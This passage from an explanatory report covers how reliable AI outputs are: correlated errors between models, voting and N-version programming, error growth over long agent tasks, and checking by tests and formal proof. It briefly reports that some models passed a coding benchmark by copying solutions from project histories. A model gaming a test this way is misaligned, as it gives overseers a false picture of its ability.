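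In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of this kind. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same test, then divided the average failure rate of single programs by that of the pairs. If single programs fail on 1% of tests and pairs on 0.1%, the ratio is 10.

In the missile experiment with students, the same ratio is 54, since single programs failed on 702 inputs on average and pairs on 13. In the one with coding agents, it is only about 7, since the reconstruction gives 387 and 57. A system that stops safely when two programs disagree would thus have gained much more from two students' programs than from two agents' programs, although the agents' programs were better on average.

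Almeida and colleagues had 14 models write programs for three small mathematical tasks in up to four languages and at up to five temperatures. They also collected programs that people had submitted to a contest website for the same tasks long before language models could have influenced them. They then removed the least reliable programs step by step to see whether pairing still helped when the remaining programs were reliable.

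The study found that pairing programs could improve reliability, especially when the two came from different sources, but the gain depended on the task, the programming language and the settings used to generate the programs. It concludes that language models can supply many different programs cheaply but do not remove the old problem of programs failing together. The study used only three tasks, all concerning simple properties of whole numbers, so the results may not apply to a flight-control system, where the inputs would be very different.

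The correlation between people's failures also varies from project to project. Almeida and colleagues recall an experiment by Cai and others in which trained programmers, a stable specification and a stricter development process led to far fewer joint failures than in 1986. A project can influence how much failures overlap by clarifying the specification before anyone writes a program from it.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

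The programming studies mostly counted the cases where two programs failed on the same input, whether or not their outputs matched. A vote also depends on whether the wrong answers match, because two wrong answers can outvote a right answer from a third model only if they are the same.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One of them, Stanford University's HELM, had results for 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, from the company Hugging Face, the rate among 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

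Random choice is a low standard of comparison. A good exam question includes wrong options that appeal to people who half understand the subject, so even people who had never met would agree more than a third of the time. An error in the answer key also raises agreement, because good models will all give the right answer and all be marked wrong. An operator can still use the 60% to estimate how often two wrong models will form a majority, but these effects keep it from measuring how much the models have copied from one another or from a common source.

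Some pairs of models agreed almost perfectly. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and Garg's team knew of no public connection between them. A customer who buys from two companies therefore can't be sure of getting two different models.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more than others, but on HELM, accuracy mattered more. The researchers' regression predicts that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they will give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate, while a shared company adds only two percentage points. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may increasingly be shared, although stronger models also make fewer mistakes for a vote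 to correct.

This affects any system in which one model grades another. The experiment used a model's answers as the answer key, so another model's wrong answer counted as right whenever both had made the same mistake. Every judge tested overrated models less accurate than itself, often by more when both came from the same company. Each judge also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

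Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a labour market with real CVs. Twenty models rated how well 60 people suited 30 jobs. In one simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms each picked a quarter of the applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none, because the firms would all interview the same people.

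Some of those 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the models' agreement was correct. The simulation can't distinguish shared errors from shared correct judgements. But for an applicant whom the models misjudge, applying to another firm that uses another vendor's software may provide a much weaker second opinion than it appears to.

The results were different when each firm could hire only one person. Judged by the researchers' ratings of the applicants, firms did best when they used the latest models. These were individually the most accurate but also more alike than a random selection, so accuracy helped the firms more than diversity did. Applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose.

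### Questions that 67 models all got wrong

The all-wrong rate β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, limits how accurate any method of choosing among the models' answers can be. Agreement between pairs of models doesn't determine β. Chen measured it directly for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on the same 17, giving a β of 0.052 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.081).

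A perfect method of choosing could therefore reach 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, which leaves 11 percentage points to gain in principle.

Chen compared the measured β with two predictions, 0.021 from the average correlation between the models' errors and 0.023 from the correlation for each pair of models. Both are less than half the measured rate. When Chen repeated the first comparison with random subsets of the models, the gap grew with the size of the subset, as expected if there is a small core of questions that every model gets wrong. The size of the gap also depends on how the correlation is calculated. An earlier version of the analysis treated right and wrong answers as ordinary numbers and produced a gap of 32 times instead of about 2.5.

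The result rests on 17 questions and comes from a preprint by a single author at a company. Grading errors could account for some of the 17. A program compared each answer with the official one, and Chen had already replaced an earlier grader that misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. If the new grader doesn't accept a correct answer in the form that models usually write it, all 67 models are marked wrong on that question. The best model's score of 83.6% also suggests grading errors, because Chen elsewhere lists MATH-500 as saturated, meaning that leading models have almost mastered it. Someone could settle the matter in an afternoon by reading the models' answers to the 17 questions.

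Chen found a similar pattern in programming, where 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 difficult problems. Tests that ran the programs determined the results, so the format of a written answer mattered less. Five problems are too few to estimate the rate β precisely, and its interval runs from 0.026 to 0.176.

By contrast, at least one of the 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 of the questions and had five models grade the free-text answers. This time, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong.

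Guessing probably explains much of this. If 52 models guess independently and at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is less than one in a million. No method can recognise a lucky guess, so a low β on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how much a group of models could achieve in practice.

Chen also tried to achieve some of the possible gain with four routers, which pick one model for each question. On an easier mixture of tests with 15 models, a perfect choice would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. None of the routers achieved a meaningful part of that gain. One router, itself a language model, read a description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the model with the best overall score. The questions apparently contained few clues about which model would fail.

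### When one strong model is the better purchase

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Nogueira and colleagues emphasise that the gains are modest and that the best single model did as well or better. These findings are compatible because voting improved on the average program in both studies but could not improve on the best program in either. In the missile experiment, the best programs had no failures to remove.

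So the value of voting depends on whether the buyer can tell which model is best. If a few hundred graded questions from the buyer's own work identify a clear winner, adding weaker models can do harm. Suppose that a strong model is right with probability p and two weaker ones with probability q, that all three err independently and that wrong answers agree. Majority voting beats the strong model only if

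q / (1 − q) > √(p / (1 − p))

If a strong model is 98% accurate, its odds of being right are 49 to 1. For a majority vote of three to beat it, the two other models each need odds better than 7 to 1, or 87.5% accuracy. Shared errors raise this requirement. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a set of 15 models of very unequal quality. On average, the majority was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier one.

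Combining models helps more when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the best of them. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage shrank to 2 points and could have been due to chance. An operator who already plans to generate three answers should probably use different models, but the gain is small enough to disappear if one of the three is noticeably worse.

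The other argument for redundancy is that rare faults can make it impossible to identify the best candidate. None of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed in the missile experiment, so with hindsight a single Codex program was the best choice. The acceptance tests could not have shown this, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests 92% of the time. A 95% chance of catching such a program would require about 7,150 tests with known correct outputs.

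Developers can compare the programs with one another without knowing the correct results. Since 27 of the 48 programs were right on every input, each failure of any other program during the million runs would have appeared as a disagreement. A developer could have examined a few of these inputs, traced the failures to the circumcircle calculation and corrected it. After that, one repaired program would be enough, with no need to run several and take a vote each time. This works because the fault is in code that someone can inspect and repair. When models answer a customer's question directly, there is no such code to repair, although a disagreement can still be used to refer the question to a person.

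Comparing versions cannot reveal a mistake that they all share, and the studies give no upper limit on how often this happens outside their own tasks. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) commented on a different project that had produced one program in five languages. He warned that several language models may share weaknesses, as people who were taught the same things do, and hoped for more research before anyone claims that the technique is good enough for safety-critical systems. A buyer with a less demanding task can run the candidates on the same few hundred questions, count how often they all fail, and compare the vote with the strongest model alone.

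## Experiments on tasks with many dependent steps

Voting and comparison have so far been applied to single answers and single programs. An agent that reconciles a company's accounts may take hundreds of steps, and a wrong figure at step 12 can make every later step wrong. An error rate that looks small on a test of separate questions may be far too high for a task like this.

### How success falls with length

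If an agent gets each step right with probability p and every step has to be right, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. Its chance falls to one half at

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a model gets each step right with 99% probability and its errors are independent, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. For the same chance of success, the task can be 693 steps long at 99.9% accuracy per step and 6,931 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that an improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps can therefore make the feasible task ten times longer.

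The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. If the error rate differs between tasks, the formula underestimates how many tasks the agent completes. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of the steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 57% of its 100-step tasks instead of the 37% given by the formula. The formula overestimates completion when the error rate rises during a task.

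### Models disturbed by their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy stays constant from turn to turn, using a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often.

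Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones they had written, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still almost perfect when the history contained no errors. Models made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, and larger models were no less susceptible. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

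Qwen3 models that reason before answering resisted the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped the other models, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

In another test, models had to add up many numbers in one turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate had been constant, it would have been about 1 in 10,000 steps. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones would probably manage more steps. Adding numbers is an artificial task, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic ones, including GAIA and a simulated online shop.

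### Mistakes that agents repair

A model keeping a running total has little opportunity to discover a mistake, whereas an agent that writes software gets an error message when its program crashes and can try again. *MASIF* (2026) classified about 3,000 errors in the runs of multi-agent systems by outcome. In 20.3% of cases, the agent that made the error repaired it in the same turn or the next one, and in another 14.3%, it worked around the problem. Leaving aside errors too trivial to matter, these were among the most common ways the systems absorbed an error.

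If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, its harmful error rate falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With 99% accuracy per step, a repair rate of 35% raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 52%, and a repair rate of 90% would raise it to 90%. The chance of success still declines exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly. The 35% is roughly the sum of the two shares in *MASIF*. Those shares cover errors of very different seriousness, so an operator can't assume that an agent would repair a third of the most serious errors.

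### MAKER: a vote at every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested MAKER, a system designed to correct errors before they accumulate, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as an intermediate stop. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

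MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the program copies into the next prompt. No call includes earlier replies, which limits self-conditioning.

The program discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format and requests new ones. It doesn't repair the format because Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a malformed reply often followed confused reasoning. It keeps requesting replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

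To find the chance that the right answer wins, suppose it has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has received w + k right ones. A sequence of such votes has the probability p^(w+k) (1 − p)^w. Now replace every right vote in the sequence with a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer then wins, and this sequence has the probability p^w (1 − p)^(w+k). The first probability is (p / (1 − p))^k times the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a counterpart, so the same ratio holds for the total chances of winning and losing. The chance of getting a step right is therefore

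p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote is 99% accurate, the odds that the leading answer is right are 99 to 1 after a single vote and 99^k to 1 when it leads by k votes.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of 1,048,575 steps without an error | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically none | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically none | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
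| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 requires a third more calls and makes success nearly certain instead of unlikely. With k = 5, a task could be 99 times as long and have the same chance of success.

This works only if each call covers very few steps. A reply that covers 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step is fully correct about once in 23,000 attempts, so the program would need a huge number of replies before two correct ones matched. By the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues, the whole run would cost about 23,000 times as much as with one step per call. This may also explain why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn.

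### A million moves

Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on a random selection of moves and estimated how much each model would cost to run for a 95% chance of success. Expensive reasoning models offered no advantage, because small models made few mistakes on single moves. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length before it answers, and required a lead of three votes (k = 3), which is enough for a 95% chance if the model errs less than about once in 270 moves. They set the temperature to zero for the first vote on each move and to 0.1 for the others, and limited responses to 750 tokens.

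The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. At three votes per move, this took more than 3.1 million calls. The shortest reply in the first round had 256 tokens, so the model must have generated roughly 800 million tokens or more. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more.

By the rule of three, a single perfect run shows only that the error rate per move, after voting, is probably below 3 in a million, and at the upper limit most runs would fail. The voting records are better evidence that another run would succeed. After the first three rounds, which used nearly all of the calls, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

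The records also show that some moves were much harder than others. If all moves had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. They were both wrong far more often when the researchers accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones. Discarding such replies removed some of these joint errors, and this mattered more than the small drop in the average error rate.

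Move 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. Disk 2 was on top of the third peg, and the prompt listed that peg's disks from bottom to top, starting with 14. In two sample replies, the model treated disk 14 as the top disk and put disk 13 on that peg, which the rules forbid. One reply wrote 13 at the beginning of the list and the other wrote it at the end. Replies had to match exactly to count as the same answer, so the program split the wrong votes between two answers. If the model had always written the disk in the same place, those votes would have gone to a single wrong answer, which would have been closer to outvoting the right one.

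### What the puzzle made easy

Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a complete strategy. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move with another disk. This tests whether a model can carry out instructions, but not whether it could have devised them. Cognizant, the company behind MAKER, announced the result in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describing it as flawless execution of a known plan and naming planning and generating ideas as the next step.

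A short conventional program could also have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say that the solution wasn't the point. But it means that a perfect checker was available, and they used only part of one. Their format test rejected any position in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice, since such a position can't be right.

The puzzle also has one correct reply per move, in a fixed notation, so a program can count votes by comparing text. Two correct paragraphs of a contract may share almost no words, so a second model would have to decide whether they agree. The puzzle also requires the model to know only the positions of 20 disks, which fit in a few short lists. An agent negotiating with a supplier would have to decide what matters in three weeks of correspondence to shorten it that much, and it could decide wrongly.

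The most demanding condition is that no wrong answer can be more likely than the right one at any step. Suppose that at one step the right answer has a 40% probability and a single wrong answer has 60%. Voting selects the right answer 23% of the time with k = 3, but only 2% of the time with k = 10. In a task of a million steps, one such step makes failure likely, and raising k makes it more likely. The researchers found no step of this kind in the puzzle, but they acknowledge that a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason. They propose rewording the prompt between votes when errors repeat.

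### Less regular tasks

In a second experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini divide the work itself. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined them. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, far more than the model did alone. The model had to plan the steps as well as carry them out, though every problem still had one right answer that a calculator could confirm.

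Majority voting is less reliable for software. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports the results of 30 separate attempts at each of 55 coding tasks. On 23 of the tasks (42%), at least half of the attempts failed, so a majority vote would have failed or tied. All 30 attempts succeeded on many of the other tasks, and all 30 failed on at least one. These results are for votes on whole tasks. Smaller steps might be easier, but someone would have to divide the task so that every step is easy, and finding that division may be part of the difficulty.

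Repeated errors are also more common in some kinds of work. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors when they approve or reject work, for example in code review. The estimated correlation between repeated samples from one model was close to 1, so extra votes added almost nothing. Errors from different models were less correlated, but the correlation was still clear.

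In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) tested how finely to divide work that is less uniform than moving disks. Agents worked out the value-added tax on 40 invented cross-border sales. Each case required five decisions, such as which country's rules apply and whether the customer must pay the tax instead of the supplier. The last decision depended on all the others. Santos assigned the five decisions to between one and five agents and ran each case five times.

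One agent that made all the decisions was right 72% of the time, and five agents that made one decision each were right 77% of the time. The two arrangements in between both reached 83%. The single agent tended to go wrong when choosing the country, while the five specialists more often failed at the final decision, which combined the other agents' results. The gap between 83% and 77% was smaller than the threshold set in advance for a meaningful difference. The experiment had no vote at each decision, so it doesn't test MAKER as a whole, but it gives a reason to doubt that the smallest steps are always best.

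Santos also introduced faults on purpose. When an agent failed to respond or a shared tool stopped working, every arrangement recovered. But when an agent received one invented record in the correct format, accuracy fell in every arrangement, most of all in those with many specialists. An agent that sees only its own part of the case is less likely to notice that a record contradicts the rest. MAKER's discarding rule would not have helped, because the record was correctly formatted.

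### Errors that spread between agents

The simplest estimate of how errors add up across agents resembles the one for steps. Suppose n agents each do a separate part of a job and err independently with probability p, and one bad part spoils the result. The job then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) notes that this is at most n times the failure rate of one agent. If another agent inspects every part and catches a share d of the errors, the error rate per part falls to p(1 − d). With five agents and an error rate of 5%, the job fails 23% of the time without a checker and 6% of the time with one that catches three quarters of the errors. The estimate leaves out the chance that the checker rejects or spoils good work.

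*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each arrangement had the same tools and a similar computing budget. In one, a single agent did everything. In another, several agents worked independently, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a third, a central agent divided up the work and checked the results. The table gives the average success rates on four sets of tasks, some of them calculated from the published percentage changes.

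| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Central agent checks the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work with software tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The checked arrangement did better than the independent one in all four rows, but it clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis, where agents can research different aspects at the same time. In Minecraft, where each action depends on the last, the central agent used up the budget by assigning others to look up recipes and inventories that a single agent could see at once. On a fifth set, system administration through typed commands, independent agents did slightly better than a single agent, while the checked arrangement did 19% worse. That comparison used only 20 tasks per model and arrangement.

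The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and centrally checked ones only 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the text that the agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work caused by poor coordination. *Biological Motifs* sets the figures beside its limit on failure probabilities, but they are not ratios of failure rates. On financial analysis, a single agent already fails 65% of the time, so no system could fail more than about 1.5 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the corresponding ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. Central checking still seems to limit errors, but far less than the first two figures suggest.

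Agents can also persuade each other of wrong answers. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, larger models that see one another's answers reach almost complete agreement and correct hardly any errors, while smaller ones remain more independent. The paper attributes this to larger models giving more persuasive reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which offers a mathematical theory of when checks between agents stop errors, excludes debates because the messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. MAKER avoids this problem because its voters never see each other's replies.

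Adding layers of supervision does little to correct errors that all the workers share. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a supervisor who counts nine votes with one who sees only the majority verdicts of three groups of three. If each worker errs independently 10% of the time, the first supervisor is wrong in 0.09% of cases and the second in 0.23%. These rates rise to 1.1% and 1.2% if one case in a hundred misleads all the workers, for example through a false record in a shared file, and each then errs 90% of the time. Most of the remaining errors come from these misleading cases, and neither supervisor can detect them by counting votes.

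## Checking outputs by execution, formal proof or another model

Voting among outputs cannot reveal an error they all share, but checking the answer itself sometimes can. If three models agree that 10,403 is 97 × 107, a calculator shows that all three are wrong. Few tasks have such a quick and conclusive check. Many checks miss some wrong answers, and some answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

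### Which answers are easy to check

Factorising 10,403 by hand means trying the primes one after another. The first 25, from 2 to 97, all leave a remainder, and then 101 goes in exactly 103 times. Checking the result takes one multiplication. The difference in effort is much greater for larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product within a lifetime.

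The table lists six tasks, roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Task | How someone checks the answer | What can still be wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Factorising a number | Multiply the factors | Nothing, if the factors are also prime |
| Writing a program that comes with tests | Run the tests | The program's behaviour on inputs that the tests leave out |
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | Run a proof checker | The formal statement, if it doesn't say what people meant |
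| Making a factual claim with a source | Find and read the source | The source |
| Forecasting | Wait, and collect many forecasts | The next forecast, if conditions change |
| Giving advice | Often impossible | Almost anything |

Running a set of tests or a proof checker takes little effort, but somebody first has to write the tests or state the theorem in formal language. Checking a forecast needs no such preparation, but a single outcome is weak evidence of the forecast's quality. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound. Advice is even harder to check, because someone who turns down a job on a model's advice never finds out how the job would have gone.

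How hard an output is to check also depends on the kind of claim it contains. Suppose a tenant uses a model to review her lease. If the output quotes a clause that lets the landlord raise the rent twice a year, she can check it in a minute. If the output is that the lease contains no unusual clauses, she has to read the whole lease. Developers can sometimes make checking easier by asking for a different kind of output. Checking a summary of a tax rule takes an expert, but anyone can run a program that calculates the tax and compare its results with last year's bills.

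### What an accepted answer is worth

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, and a model is right in 10% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right 69% of the time. If the model is right in only 1% of its attempts, the checker accepts 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time. In general, if p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the rate of false acceptance, meaning the share of wrong answers that the checker approves,

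share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) f)

When f is 5%, acceptance multiplies an answer's odds of being right by 20. Odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99.

More attempts at the same question don't change these figures. A system that tries until the checker accepts an answer needs about 7 attempts on average in the first case and 17 in the second, but that answer is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first attempt, because the odds are the same each time. A second checker would help if it made different mistakes, but running the same tests twice would not. If the second checker also accepted 5% of wrong answers, independently of the first checker, 98% of the answers that passed both would be right in the first case.

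Rejecting right answers is relatively harmless only if the checker never accepts a wrong one, because the system can then try again. If the checker in the first example rejects half of the right answers and still accepts 5% of the wrong ones, it lets through 50 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 69% to 53%.

When questions differ in difficulty, allowing more attempts makes accepted answers less reliable. For example, a model might be right in 50% of its attempts on half of the questions and in 1% on the other half, with the same 5% false acceptance rate. The system stops at the first accepted answer or when it runs out of attempts.

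| Attempts allowed | Questions with a right answer accepted | Questions with a wrong answer accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 4% | 87% |
| 2 | 38% | 7% | 85% |
| 5 | 49% | 13% | 79% |
| 20 | 54% | 32% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 56% | 44% | 56% |

The model solves most of the easier questions within a few attempts. Later attempts are almost all on harder questions, where most answers that pass the check are wrong.

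Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this pattern in models of that time. They used two sets of short programming tasks, generating at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. The original tests served as the checker. They then used much longer sets of tests for the same tasks to identify which of the accepted programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

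The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. In many cases, a weaker model's accepted programs were right less often than the first attempts of GPT-4o, a stronger model, so no number of attempts could have closed the gap. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests. The formula predicts the same pattern without that explanation, because even if f is the same for every model, a smaller p means that a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong.

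They also scored each accepted program 1 if it was right and subtracted a penalty if it was wrong. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though they deducted nothing for computation. Under this scoring, the best number for the invented questions in the table is two. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to use the model at all. The decline was much steeper for some models than for others, and the researchers found no reason for the difference.

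The same arithmetic applies to current models, which would solve nearly all of these short tasks. With p at 90% and f at 5%, an accepted answer is right 99.4% of the time. The benefit lasts only while the tasks stay that easy for the model, and people tend to give better models harder work. Stroebl and colleagues also used tests that people had written and refined. In ordinary use, a model often writes its own tests, which may repeat any misunderstanding it has of the request.

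### Tests that are wrong

Professional test sets accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones. SWE-bench Pro is a widely used collection of programming tasks from the histories of real software projects. A model succeeds at a task if, after its change, the project passes new tests for that change without failing the old ones. On the 731 public tasks, the success rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken.

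An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents ran the tests and inspected the projects, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced software engineers looked at each task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

Many of the broken tasks reject correct work. Their tests require details that the task description never mentions, or the description omits a requirement or misleads the model. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a separate audit of the whole set, cites tests that require the exact class names from the original project. It estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

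Other tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. False acceptances are probably harder to find than false rejections, because a wrongly accepted program looks like a success and leaves no failure to investigate. The detailed reviews also covered only the 286 tasks from the filter, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

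The two headline figures also imply that models pass many broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. Others may come from models that had access to the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

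In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro from an older set that had turned out to be faulty. Months later, the company withdrew that advice. OpenAI uses such results in decisions about releasing models, so a faulty test can affect releases as well as rankings.

Wrong answer keys, like those among the 24 faulty airline tasks in τ-bench, can also distort measurements of consistency. An agent that always does the right thing fails such a task every time, so the mistake in the key looks like a consistent error by the agent. Retrying until the test passes is counterproductive on such a task, because only a wrong answer can pass.

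### What a proof checker establishes

Formal proof comes closest to removing false acceptance. Lean is a language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. It includes tools called tactics, which search for proofs automatically and may contain bugs. But each tactic must produce a complete proof in a very simple core language, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof. According to the Lean reference manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the whole system.

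The same protection applies to proofs from a language model, because the kernel checks the finished proof, however unreliable the process that produced it. If f is zero, the formula gives 100% for any p above zero, so a system can discard a million failed attempts and keep the one that passes.

The kernel is also a program and can have faults. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reported a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof. A long-standing remedy is to write a second version of the program. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete independent checker for current Lean proofs, which runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. If both checkers are used, a bogus proof has to exploit a fault in each. For high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI", the Lean manual recommends writing the theorem's statement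 separately in a trusted setting, then using a tool to confirm that the proof proves exactly that statement.

No automated check can establish whether a formal statement means what people intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a valid proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although most readers would assume ordinary subtraction and expect −1.

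For some theorems, a person can confirm what has been formally proved by reading one line. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, which involves nothing more complicated than addition and powers. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude produced a complete formal proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's technical account, the people involved wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. Nobody needs to read the 13 million lines to know that the theorem holds. Kevin Buzzard, a formalisation expert at Imperial College London, confirmed that the proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics.

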